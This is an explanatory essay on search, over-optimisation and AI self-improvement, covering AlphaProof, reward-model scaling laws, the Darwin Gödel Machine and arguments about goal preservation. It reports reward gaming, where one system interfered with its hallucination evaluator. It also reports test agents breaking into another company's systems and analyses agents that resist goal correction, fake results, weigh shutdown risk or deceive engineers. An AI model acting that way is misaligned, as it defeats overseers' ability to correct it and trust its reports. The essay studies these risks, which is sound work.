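Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the question a person had in mind. Even with an evaluator this reliable, people have to say exactly what they want. Experts translated the olympiad problems by hand for this reason. If they had left out a condition, AlphaProof might have found a valid proof of the wrong statement.

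### DeepSeek's failed attempt

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to copy AlphaZero's method while developing a reasoning model, but abandoned the attempt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the developers prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags so that a tree search could branch between them. A value model, which estimates how promising an unfinished answer is, guided the search. The developers trained both models on the questions and the answers that the search produced, and repeated the process.

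One obstacle was the number of possible continuations. A chess position offers about thirty moves, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can choose the next two tokens in ten billion ways. The developers limited how far the search could expand each branch, but the model could then get stuck on a mediocre approach. The other obstacle was the value model, which guides every step of the search and which they found hard to train. They concluded that tree search can improve answers if a good value model already exists, but that using search to make a language model steadily better remains a significant challenge.

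They also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, but it was hard to define a step or tell whether one was right, and using a network to judge the steps led to over-optimisation. For the reasoning training, they settled on simple rules that check the final answer and its format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a reconstruction of the project's history, notes that they avoided a learned reward model at this stage because it too might lead to over-optimisation. The finished model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks.

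*DeepSearch* (2025) suggests that tree search can help in training, despite DeepSeek's experience. It reports an average of 62.95% on a set of mathematics tests for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with tree search. This was the best result for a model of that size at the time, and the training took 5.7 times fewer GPU-hours than longer training without search. But the model was small, and the training problems had answers that a program could check.

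It's hard to tell how much the strongest commercial models search, because companies publish too little about their systems. Google DeepMind reported a gold-medal score at the 2025 olympiad with a version of Gemini that worked in ordinary language and explored several solutions in parallel. Zhang, Qu and colleagues compared 23 models in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), and at least three of the five best planners were reasoning models, including GPT-5 at its highest reasoning effort. Learned reasoning therefore seems to be the usual way to use extra inference compute, sometimes with parallel attempts, but undisclosed tree search can't be ruled out.

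### Throwing away the right answer

DeepSeek found it hard to train a network to judge unfinished answers, and an experiment with smaller models shows what happens when such a network is unreliable. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared a simple search with repeated sampling. The search writes several candidate steps, scores each partial solution and continues from the best few. In repeated sampling, the language model writes the same number of complete solutions without guidance. A method succeeded on a problem if at least one of its solutions was correct.

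The search was usually well ahead of repeated sampling with one solution per problem, but behind with 32. The next table gives the search's lead in percentage points when the evaluator estimated each partial solution's chance of leading to the right answer.

| Problems | Lead with 1 solution | Lead with 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Middle level | +21.3 | −15.6 |
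| Hardest level | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Hardest level, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

In 77% to 89% of the failures, the language model had written partial solutions that could have led to the right answer, but the evaluator ranked them all too low to keep. This happened most often when good partial solutions were rare, which is when people most need a search. Choosing among the candidates partly at random improved the selection by up to about 12 percentage points, because it sometimes kept a good solution that had a low score.

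The comparison favours repeated sampling, because somebody still has to recognise the right answer among the 32. A proof checker can do that, but someone asking for business advice usually can't. Yu and colleagues used models with only 7 billion parameters and didn't test whether larger evaluators or more training data would fix the problem. Still, the result is evidence that a deeper search doesn't always make a system more capable, and the same evaluator would probably have discarded workable plans if the search had been planning a robbery.

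### How far can a search push a score?

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know how good each answer really is, and having people judge enough answers is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large reward model and treated its scores as the true quality of the answers. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of about 90,000 pairs of answers. In one experiment, a language model wrote *n* answers to a prompt, a small reward model selected the one it scored highest, and the large reward model then scored that answer.

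Picking the best of *n* answers is the simplest kind of search, and it has an exact formula for how strongly it selects. Give each answer a rank *u* between 0 and 1, equal to the share of ordinary answers that score below it. A single answer is equally likely to have any rank. The best of *n* has a probability density of $n u^{n-1}$ at rank *u*, because the other *n* − 1 answers must all rank lower. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the answers that the search picks gives

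$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would ordinarily write. It is measured here in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The formula gives about 1.8 nats for the best of 16 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 12.8 for the best of a million. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many answers.

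Gao and colleagues found that the true quality of the chosen answer follows the curve

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

The constant α reflects how fast quality rises at first, and β how fast errors offset that rise. The researchers fitted this curve to results with up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held when they tested it with up to 60,000. Quality peaks when *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level when *d* is twice that, at four times as many nats. The values α = 1 and β = 0.25 are invented, but they show how gradual the rise and fall are.

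| Answers | Nats | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 0.38 |
| 24,000,000 | 16.0 | 0.00 |

In this example, choosing the answer that the small reward model scores highest out of 24 million is no better than taking the first one, even though the top score is higher than it was with fewer answers.

Random errors in the score can't explain this fall. Suppose the score equals true quality plus random noise, and both follow bell curves with equal spread. Half of any rise in the score is then real, so the chosen answer keeps getting better, though more slowly than the score rises. Gao and colleagues concluded that the fall in quality must have another cause. Very unusual answers may score too high because of systematic mistakes in the reward model.

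"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that larger reward models and more training data gave better results. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters left the gap between apparent and true quality almost unchanged. More hardware therefore doesn't automatically make over-optimisation worse, and it may help if developers use some of it for the reward model.

A search that selects at every step can move much further with fewer samples. Choosing the best of 16 options at each of ten steps adds up to about 18 nats and takes only 160 samples. A system choosing among complete plans would have to generate about 250 million of them to move as far. But Gao and colleagues found that nats are a poor way to compare different methods, so the ten small choices wouldn't necessarily do as much damage. Reinforcement learning, for instance, used many more nats than picking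 the best answer, but reached a higher peak in true quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of human feedback limits the benefit of searching. In their theoretical model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the evaluator learns from *M* comparisons between pairs of answers. No method of selection can then gain more than

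$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the number of nats and *p* is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In the most generous case, *p* = 1, and 1,000 comparisons support about 7.6 nats, or the best of roughly 5,400 answers. Searching further can't raise the limit without more comparisons. Even a million comparisons would raise it by only about 38%.

The experiments tested the prediction with up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest true quality that any amount of search achieved closely followed the square root of the logarithm of *M*, the number of comparisons, even when noise reversed about a third of them. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. These limits apply only to evaluators that learn from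 comparisons, which a program that counts paperclips doesn't need to do.

### Useless output or a competent catastrophe

Over-optimisation might protect people from a system with a crude goal, because a long search may select a plan about which the evaluator or the predictor is badly wrong, and such a plan may not accomplish anything.

This protection depends on which kind of plan the search finds. Suppose a search keeps the plan with the highest predicted number of paperclips. Most plans would make 10. One in 1,000 would make 100, which the predictor predicts correctly, but would also seriously harm people. One in 10,000 is nonsense, but the predictor wrongly predicts that it would make 1,000.

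| Plans generated | Picks an ordinary plan | Picks a harmful plan | Picks nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 57% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 4% | 70% | 26% |
| 50,000 | 0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Within a range of intermediate strengths, the search usually picks a harmful plan that works, while a weak search is fairly safe and a very strong one is mostly useless. If a better predictor makes nonsense plans a hundred times rarer, a search that generates 50,000 plans picks a harmful one 95% of the time. Pressman's argument assumes that developers strengthen the predictor and the search together, which is when over-optimisation offers the least protection.

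A system that acts and observes the results can also recover from a nonsensical plan. If the plan produces no paperclips, the system can lower its estimate of that plan and try another. Errors persist if the system can't observe them or if they affect the measurement itself. For example, a plan that interferes with the paperclip counter would keep looking successful.

In AlphaProof, neither the prediction of each step's result nor the check on the finished proof is seriously wrong, because Lean does both, and more search kept solving more problems. A program that counts real paperclips would be almost as reliable a measure of paperclips. It would be a terrible measure of what people want, but the search would be no worse at producing paperclips. Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation as a gap between the score and what people want, and a machine can be competent at raising the score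 however wide that gap becomes.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates harm caused by successfully pursuing an incomplete goal from harm caused by poor execution. It also points out that whether an incomplete goal is dangerous depends on the task, the surroundings and the actions available. A chess program's goal leaves out nearly everything people care about, but the omission does no harm.

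Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a stronger claim in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They set out conditions under which a system that pursues a fixed goal defined by outcomes provably leads to catastrophe through extraordinary competence, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results, much as the curve Gao and colleagues found peaks at a moderate amount of search.

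Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any goal that current industrial methods produce. But they acknowledge that most known cases of over-optimisation have been harmless and that changing the goal typically solves the problem. Developers don't usually keep a goal fixed, so the disagreement is mostly about whether they would notice a dangerous goal while they could still change it. They would have that chance if the system failed early and obviously, but might not if it worked well until it could cause serious harm.

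### Do models use their full abilities?

Whether a language model would pursue a goal hard without an outside search is a separate matter. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether models use all their abilities when somebody gives them a task. They defined goal-directedness as

$$\frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

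In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. Everitt and colleagues tested each model on the parts of the task separately, then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it had in those tests. Goal-directedness is the model's actual improvement over random choice, divided by the improvement it would achieve if it used its abilities fully, so even a weak model can score 1. For example, suppose random choice gives an average height of 15 cm and a model using its abilities fully would average 17.5 cm. If the model actually averages 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6.

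In spring 2025 tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, most fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have reached it. Encouraging the models to try harder helped only a little.

We can't infer much from these results about a system with an explicit search. An outside program can order another measurement whenever that would raise the predicted score, so the search makes up for the model's lack of persistence. The test also gave the models their goals, so it can't show which goals they would choose. It left out reasoning models because they kept making up the simulation's replies instead of waiting for them.

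The models are also old now, and newer agents have gone much further than their developers intended. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to reports that OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR published in August.

### Plans that work and do harm

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models avoid dangers without being told to. In one example, a household robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It could leave the knife on the table or shut it in a drawer. Both plans achieve the goal, but the first leaves the knife within the child's reach. A program checks each plan against a list of dangerous conditions that the model isn't given, such as placing the knife on a table near a child.

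On 1,044 of the harder tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan only 0.4% of the time, but more than 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting did better, although nearly one in five of its workable plans was dangerous. About half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's workable plans were dangerous.

Among 18 models with published sizes, the ability to plan rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, while the tendency to avoid danger rose by only 4.5 points. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, produced workable plans on about 0.5% of tasks, so it could rarely produce one that was also dangerous. One of the largest produced workable plans on 99.3% of tasks, and about 43% of those plans were dangerous. This fits Marklund and colleagues' point that incompetence can be safe, although the harm here comes from overlooking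 a danger, not from seeking power.

Factors other than size also mattered. Three reasoning models from OpenAI and Google avoided danger in 71% to 81% of cases, compared with 38% to 57% for the 18 models with published sizes. Reasoning alone didn't explain the difference, because reasoning models with published weights were also in the lower group. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the companies' training methods also matter, but can't identify which part of the training is responsible.

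None of this tested a tree search, but it shows what errors a search would inherit if a language model supplied its predictions. If the model doesn't predict that the child might pick up the knife, the evaluator can't lower the plan's score for that risk. An evaluator that rewards short plans, as AlphaProof's rewards short proofs, would make the problem worse. In a simplified version of the knife example, the dangerous plan takes two actions and the safe one takes four, so such an evaluator would score the dangerous plan higher. Zhang and colleagues found that models were more likely to miss a danger when avoiding it took extra actions.

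A search could also do better than the language models did if its evaluator included the list of dangerous conditions. It could then reject every plan that triggered one and keep looking until it found the drawer. Each of the benchmark's 12,279 tasks comes with such a list, but a robot in a real kitchen would not have one.

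## Could such a system improve itself?

AlphaProof already improves itself in a limited sense, because its language model trains on proofs found by its own search. A search can also look for better computer programs, including the program that does the searching. And AI companies now use their models to do part of the research for the next models. Engineers set up all three routes, though some depend on people much more than others. Whether a system with a fixed goal would choose to improve itself depends on how it judges its own future.

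### Training on what the search finds

A search often picks a better action than the predictor would have picked alone. In expert iteration, developers train the predictor to pick that action without searching, then run the search again with the improved predictor. AlphaZero learns by repeating this cycle.

1. It plays games against itself, searching before every move.
2. It records each position, how the search divided its visits among the moves, and who went on to win.
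3. Training moves the network's priors towards those shares of visits, and its value estimates towards the actual results.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next round of games.

A simplified loop shows how fast this can work. Suppose the predictor writes 16 plans and the evaluator picks the best. Training then makes each type of plan as common among the predictor's proposals as it was among the winners. If the evaluator always prefers one type, which makes up a share *p* of the proposals at the start, its share after *k* rounds is

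$$1-(1-p)^{16^k}$$

| Rounds of training | Type starts at 1 in 100 | Type starts at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 15% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 92% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 34% |
| 4 | 100% | 99.9% |

Three rounds have the same effect as one search through 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 plans, although the system never compares more than 16 at a time.

The formula applies equally to brilliant plans and to nonsense that the evaluator overrates. If such nonsense makes up one plan in 10,000, a single search through 16 plans would hardly ever find it, but after four rounds of training the predictor would propose almost nothing else. An evaluator that is good enough for one search may therefore be far too unreliable for repeated rounds of search and training.

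AlphaZero can correct its errors because the rules of the game determine who wins. If its network overrates a move, AlphaZero loses games by playing it, and training on the results lowers the estimate. AlphaProof gets similar correction from Lean, which rejects any proof with a gap. DeepSeek guided its search with a trained value model, and couldn't get repeated rounds of search and training to keep improving its language model. Trying to run a business well also produces results eventually, but they arrive slowly, and nobody can replay the same year many times.

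This kind of loop also changes only the network. People wrote AlphaZero's search and training procedure, and neither changed as its play improved.

### Searching for better programs

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, applies search to computer code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a 2025 paper on its use in mathematics, describes how the system works. A language model alters some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, typically supplied by the user, scores the new ones. The next round starts from the best programs, as in natural selection.

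Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several improvements to how Google builds AI. A new scheduling rule for data centres recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. A redesigned circuit for multiplying matrices went into a forthcoming AI chip after checks confirmed that it still worked correctly. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve itself runs on. That piece of code ran 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

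The Gemini result is a real but small case of an AI system speeding up work on its successor. If speeding up one piece of code by 23% cut total training time by 1%, that code took up only about 5% of the total, so making it instantaneous would have saved no more than about 5%. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive cuts of 1%. Shorter training also doesn't make a model more capable unless Google uses the time saved for something that does.

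A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of chips. It also reported that the system had taken two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, where similar work had taken people months. These are the company's accounts of its own product. But the method doesn't depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source program of the same kind that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Google's version has been generally available to its cloud customers since July 2026, according to Anant Nawalgaria, a Google product manager.

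People still have to say what counts as better. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. AlphaEvolve can do weeks of engineering in days once someone has written a good evaluator, but writing the evaluator may be the slow part.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program its user supplies, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine improves its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for most changes to a real AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing.

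The system started with a simple coding agent, a language model (a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, an agent reads the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version takes a coding test and joins an archive if it can still edit code. The system tends to choose high-scoring agents with few descendants as the next parents, but it can choose any agent in the archive.

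After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test built from real faults in software projects. The original agent solved 20%. Some changes gave the agent better editing tools. Another had it make several attempts at each task and use a language model to choose the best, so the program had in effect given itself a simple search and an evaluator.

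Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions. When the original agent did all the rewriting, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements. When the system kept only its latest version, one bad change made later progress harder. The archive avoided this, and the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

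On Polyglot, a second coding benchmark, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used to compare agents, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent did about equally well on both, so nearly a third of the apparent gain seems to have come from selecting the highest of many scores on a small test. The SWE-bench agent's improvements carried over to a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of tasks and the improved one 59.5%.

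In a side experiment on reducing hallucination, one version of the system raised its score by interfering with how the evaluator detected hallucinations, instead of by hallucinating less. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the resulting problems worse with each generation. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and reported no evidence of malicious behaviour.

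The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change its language model or the procedure that selected parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several successors. One, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, evaluates an agent by all its descendants, a form of longer look-ahead. Another, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further by letting the system rewrite its instructions for improving itself. The system added a lasting memory and a way to track its performance. The improvement procedures it developed while reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots also helped when the researchers applied them to grading olympiad mathematics. But the language model, the tasks and the evaluation stayed fixed, and the researchers say they haven't established self-accelerating improvement.

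In all these programs, as in Pressman's argument, ability is only a means to an end. Selection favours a more capable version because it scores higher on a test that people chose. This shows that a system can get better at improving itself without any goal of becoming more intelligent, though it doesn't show that a crude goal could survive in a superintelligence.

### AI systems as researchers

Improving the language model itself takes research into data and training methods, among other things. In "When AI builds itself" (June 2026), Anthropic said Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude, supervised by people, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which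 handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities.

These companies are measuring themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share of work Claude does also differs from the speedup it produces. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people put all their effort into the other 74%, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). On the same assumptions, Claude would have to do half the work to double the pace. Anthropic's caveat that it finds no sustained doubling of pace is therefore consistent with its other figures. A runaway of the kind economists model would also need each gain to help produce the next, which these shares don't measure.

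Research has no equivalent of Lean, either. A program can check whether code runs faster, but it may take months of experiments to learn whether an idea was worth pursuing. That makes it hard to build all of AI research into a loop like AlphaZero's, no matter how much of the coding a model can do.

### Which designs keep their goal?

Now suppose the system can decide whether to improve itself. The clip-maker invested in capacity because that led to more clips, so it didn't need to value intelligence for its own sake, as Land thought an advanced mind would. But an upgrade might change the system's goal as well as its capacity. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out which kinds of agent would allow their goals to change.

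In their model, each action affects the world and also sets the agent's next goal or decision rule. In their example, a general AI plays chess by typing its moves, and a bug lets it type a command that changes its goal so that every outcome, even a loss, gets the top score of 1.

Some invented numbers show why the design matters. Suppose the agent wins half its games, scores 1 for each win, and counts each game 90% as much as the one before. If it keeps its goal, its expected total is 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5. If it enters the command while playing the current game normally, it will have no reason to win later games, so suppose it loses them all.

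| Type of agent | Scores the future by | Assumes later moves come from | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Its present decision rule | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present decision rule | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its changed self | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command because it counts the easy scores it would give itself later. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it doesn't foresee that the change would affect how it plays, so it might ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees the lost games and judges them by its present goal, so it doesn't change the goal.

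Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts out making the best choices will only change itself into versions that serve its original goal equally well, though it can still make its code faster. Bill Hibbard had proved a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but assumed that an agent modifies itself only if it expects a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues' proof covers agents that break ties in any way.

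The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It also doesn't rule out cheating by altering something outside the agent. A realistic chess-playing agent might still change the chess program to report wins it hadn't earned, because that would alter the evidence and leave its goal intact. If the designers specified the wrong goal, a realistic agent would resist their attempts to correct it.

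An outside search scores imagined futures with its present evaluator, so it isn't hedonistic. But a standard tree search also assumes that it will make all later choices the same way it does now. If it can rewrite its own evaluator, the search is realistic only if its predictor can forecast how the rewritten system would behave. Otherwise, it is ignorant and could lose its goal by mistake.

### Why AIXI can't represent itself

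AIXI's equation contains the same assumption. Every "max" stands for a future choice by AIXI, so each future it considers contains an undamaged AIXI that still maximises the same reward. Nothing that happens inside a program *q*, which represents a possible world, can change how AIXI chooses its next action.

Adding more detail to the programs wouldn't solve this. AIXI considers every world a computer could simulate, but no computer can carry out AIXI's own calculation, so none of those simulated worlds can contain an exact copy of AIXI. AIXI might learn that hitting its hardware tends to lower its reward, but it couldn't represent a blow that changed or ended its decision-making, because its equation has it choosing the best action in every remaining cycle.

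This blind spot offers little protection against the system that Pressman describes. Even a program that can run on a real computer can't fully simulate its own search in less time than the search takes, but it rarely needs to. With a rough picture of itself and a language model's knowledge of computers and companies, a search can predict that there will be fewer paperclips if somebody wipes its server and more if somebody adds chips, and it can plan accordingly.

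### Would a machine fear its successor?

Salib (2024), a law professor, argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself would usually have good reason not to, because it, like people, couldn't be sure that a more capable machine would share its goals. Salib used words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser copies its goal into a stronger successor, but each machine's goal is to maximise only the clips it makes itself. The successor would then benefit from taking the original's steel. Exact copies could have the same conflict if each copy's goal refers to that copy.

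Salib's other worry is inner alignment failure, when training leaves a machine with an unintended goal. He describes an AI that learned to open chests with keys in places where chests outnumbered keys. In a new place with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys that it couldn't use. In the same way, a machine rewarded for making clips might end up with the goal of bending metal, and its successor with the goal of casting it. The successor would make more clips, but it would be a failure by the standard of the original's goal. The original couldn't copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal would be spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

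Salib concluded that AI systems are likely to gain three abilities in order of difficulty: recognising the danger, improving AI, and making a stronger AI share their goals. They would then recognise the danger before they could remove it. He predicted that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems got what they wanted. They might also agree among themselves to hold back from building stronger models, and even sabotage people's attempts to do so.

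The argument is much weaker for a search whose goal is an explicit program. The machine can copy that program exactly, and if the program counts every paperclip in the universe, the original and its successor have the same goal. Salib grants this but doubts that training on such a broad goal would teach a system much. He may be right about training, but a search outside the language model doesn't learn its goal that way. Engineers can give it a larger predictor and keep the same evaluator.

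Some risk remains even then, because the evaluator has to recognise clips in the new predictor's descriptions of the future, which is a practical version of Taylor's problem about changing world-views. And if developers use expert iteration, the predictor absorbs some of the goal, so the next predictor might absorb it differently. Salib's argument therefore applies best to systems that improve through further training. Pressman's argument relies on self-improvement through faster hardware, which Salib calls relatively low-risk.

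A maximiser may still build a successor even if it has good reason to fear that the successor's goals will differ. Suppose the successor would make 1,000 times as many clips, but has a 50% chance of pursuing something else and making none. Its expected output is still 500 times the original's. Waiting is better if it lets the original cut the risk to 5%, because the expected output rises to 950 times. But if there is a 60% chance that developers scrap the original and its plans while it waits, the expected output from waiting falls to 0.4 × 950 = 380 times, which is less than the 500 from building the successor now. Salib himself expects people to stop running obsolete models, which gives those models a reason not to wait.

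Claude plays a growing part in building its successors, which doesn't look like the pause that Salib predicted. But this doesn't clearly test his prediction, because his argument is about systems with goals they would protect, and nobody has shown that Claude has such goals.

### When engineers do the improving

Salib's argument also doesn't cover systems that people use as tools to improve AI, which he regards as a serious danger in their own right. AlphaEvolve is one such system. Pressman's paperclip maximiser wouldn't even need to help improve AI, because the staff engineers could do all the improving. They might enlarge its predictor or buy it more chips to get a better product, and the search would then pursue the same crude goal more effectively. The machine would become just as capable even if it were unable or unwilling to rewrite itself.

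Self-improvement would be slower if it required a stronger language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new version of itself about every four hours, but always around the same language model. To build a stronger one, a company has to prepare data, obtain chips and complete a training run, which usually takes months. The delay gives people more time to notice a bad goal, but only if the current version shows signs of it, and the clip-maker showed none for its first eight periods.

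Engineers also keep more control, because each upgrade needs their agreement. They can read the evaluator, change it or refuse to add chips. A realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model would resist a change to its goal, but a system that can't reach its own code would have to persuade or deceive the people who can.

This control weakens as AI systems take over more of the research, even if people still approve every change. An engineer may come to approve changes that a model has proposed, tested and explained. Google's engineers could confirm independently that AlphaEvolve's circuit worked, but they have no equally dependable way to check what goals a new language model will pursue.

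## How much hardware does search need, and who supplies it?

Pressman's paperclip maximiser gets its strength from hardware that engineers buy for it. How much hardware it would need depends largely on how many options it has to search at each step.

### The cost of looking ahead

With 30 options at each step, there are 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, possible 10-step plans. A chess program that scored a billion positions a second would need about a week to score that many. Scoring with a language model is much more expensive. If each plan cost a hundredth of a cent to score, scoring them all would cost $59 billion, and adding an eleventh step would raise the cost to about $1.8 trillion.

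A good predictor avoids most of this cost. If it narrows the 30 options at each step to the 3 most promising, only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths remain, and scoring them costs about $6. But it may discard the best plan. If the predictor has a 95% chance of keeping the best option at each step, the chance that it keeps the best ten-step plan is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 90%.

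Chess programs can also skip branches without any risk. Once the program finds a reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to look at the opponent's other replies. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, cuts a ten-step search from 590 trillion positions to about 49 million if the program always examines the best moves first, but it saves almost nothing if the order is bad. So even this method depends on a good guess about which moves are best.

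Search can make up for weak prediction too. Monte Carlo tree search with random play and no trained network will eventually find the best move in a game like chess, although it may need an enormous number of simulations. Prediction and search can therefore substitute for each other, but each also makes the other more useful. A search that can examine *B* paths and keeps *b* options at each step looks ln *B* / ln *b* steps ahead.

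| Options kept at each step | Look-ahead with 590 trillion paths | Steps added by 1,000 times more hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 15 | 3 |
| 3 | 31 | 6 |

A thousand times more hardware adds only two steps to the search if the predictor is poor, but six if it's good. This supports the part of Pressman's argument in which developers strengthen the predictor and the search together.

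### Trading training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training compute can substitute for search compute at inference. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. On a 9 × 9 board, he varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes and compared combinations of training and search that played equally well. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the inference compute needed for the same level of play by a factor of about fifteen.

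More training compute can replace search only until the search is down to a single node, when there is none left to remove. At Jones's rate, about 200 times more training compute would replace all of a network's 512-node search.

Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily, because search had seemed to need much less compute. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. So the better choice depends on how often people will use the system. Suppose a model cost $1 million to train and each answer costs $1.50. If spending another $9 million on training cuts the cost of an answer to 10 cents, the extra training pays for itself after about 6.4 million answers. A company with millions of customers would pay for that training, but someone with one problem to solve would do better to pay for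 search.

In the same experiment, a player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the time, and at that rate a player with ten times as much would win about 95% of the time. Perfect play took seven times more compute for each extra row and column on the board, so harder problems quickly use up such a lead. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

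Extra training seems to save less inference compute in language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting inference compute by a factor of ten takes between ten and a hundred times more training compute.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, discusses a less favourable estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Ord used the charts OpenAI published with o1, which showed its results on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. The training curve was roughly half as steep, so it would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain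 from 100 times more inference compute.

| Estimate | Inference compute replaced by 10 times more training |
|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | about 15 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, language models | 3 to 10 times |
| Ord, reinforcement learning for reasoning | about 3 times |

The last row is the least certain. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, that the charts contain few data points, and that better training methods can make the curve much steeper. The tradeoff between training and inference seems to exist for language models, but nobody has measured it as cleanly as Jones did for Hex.

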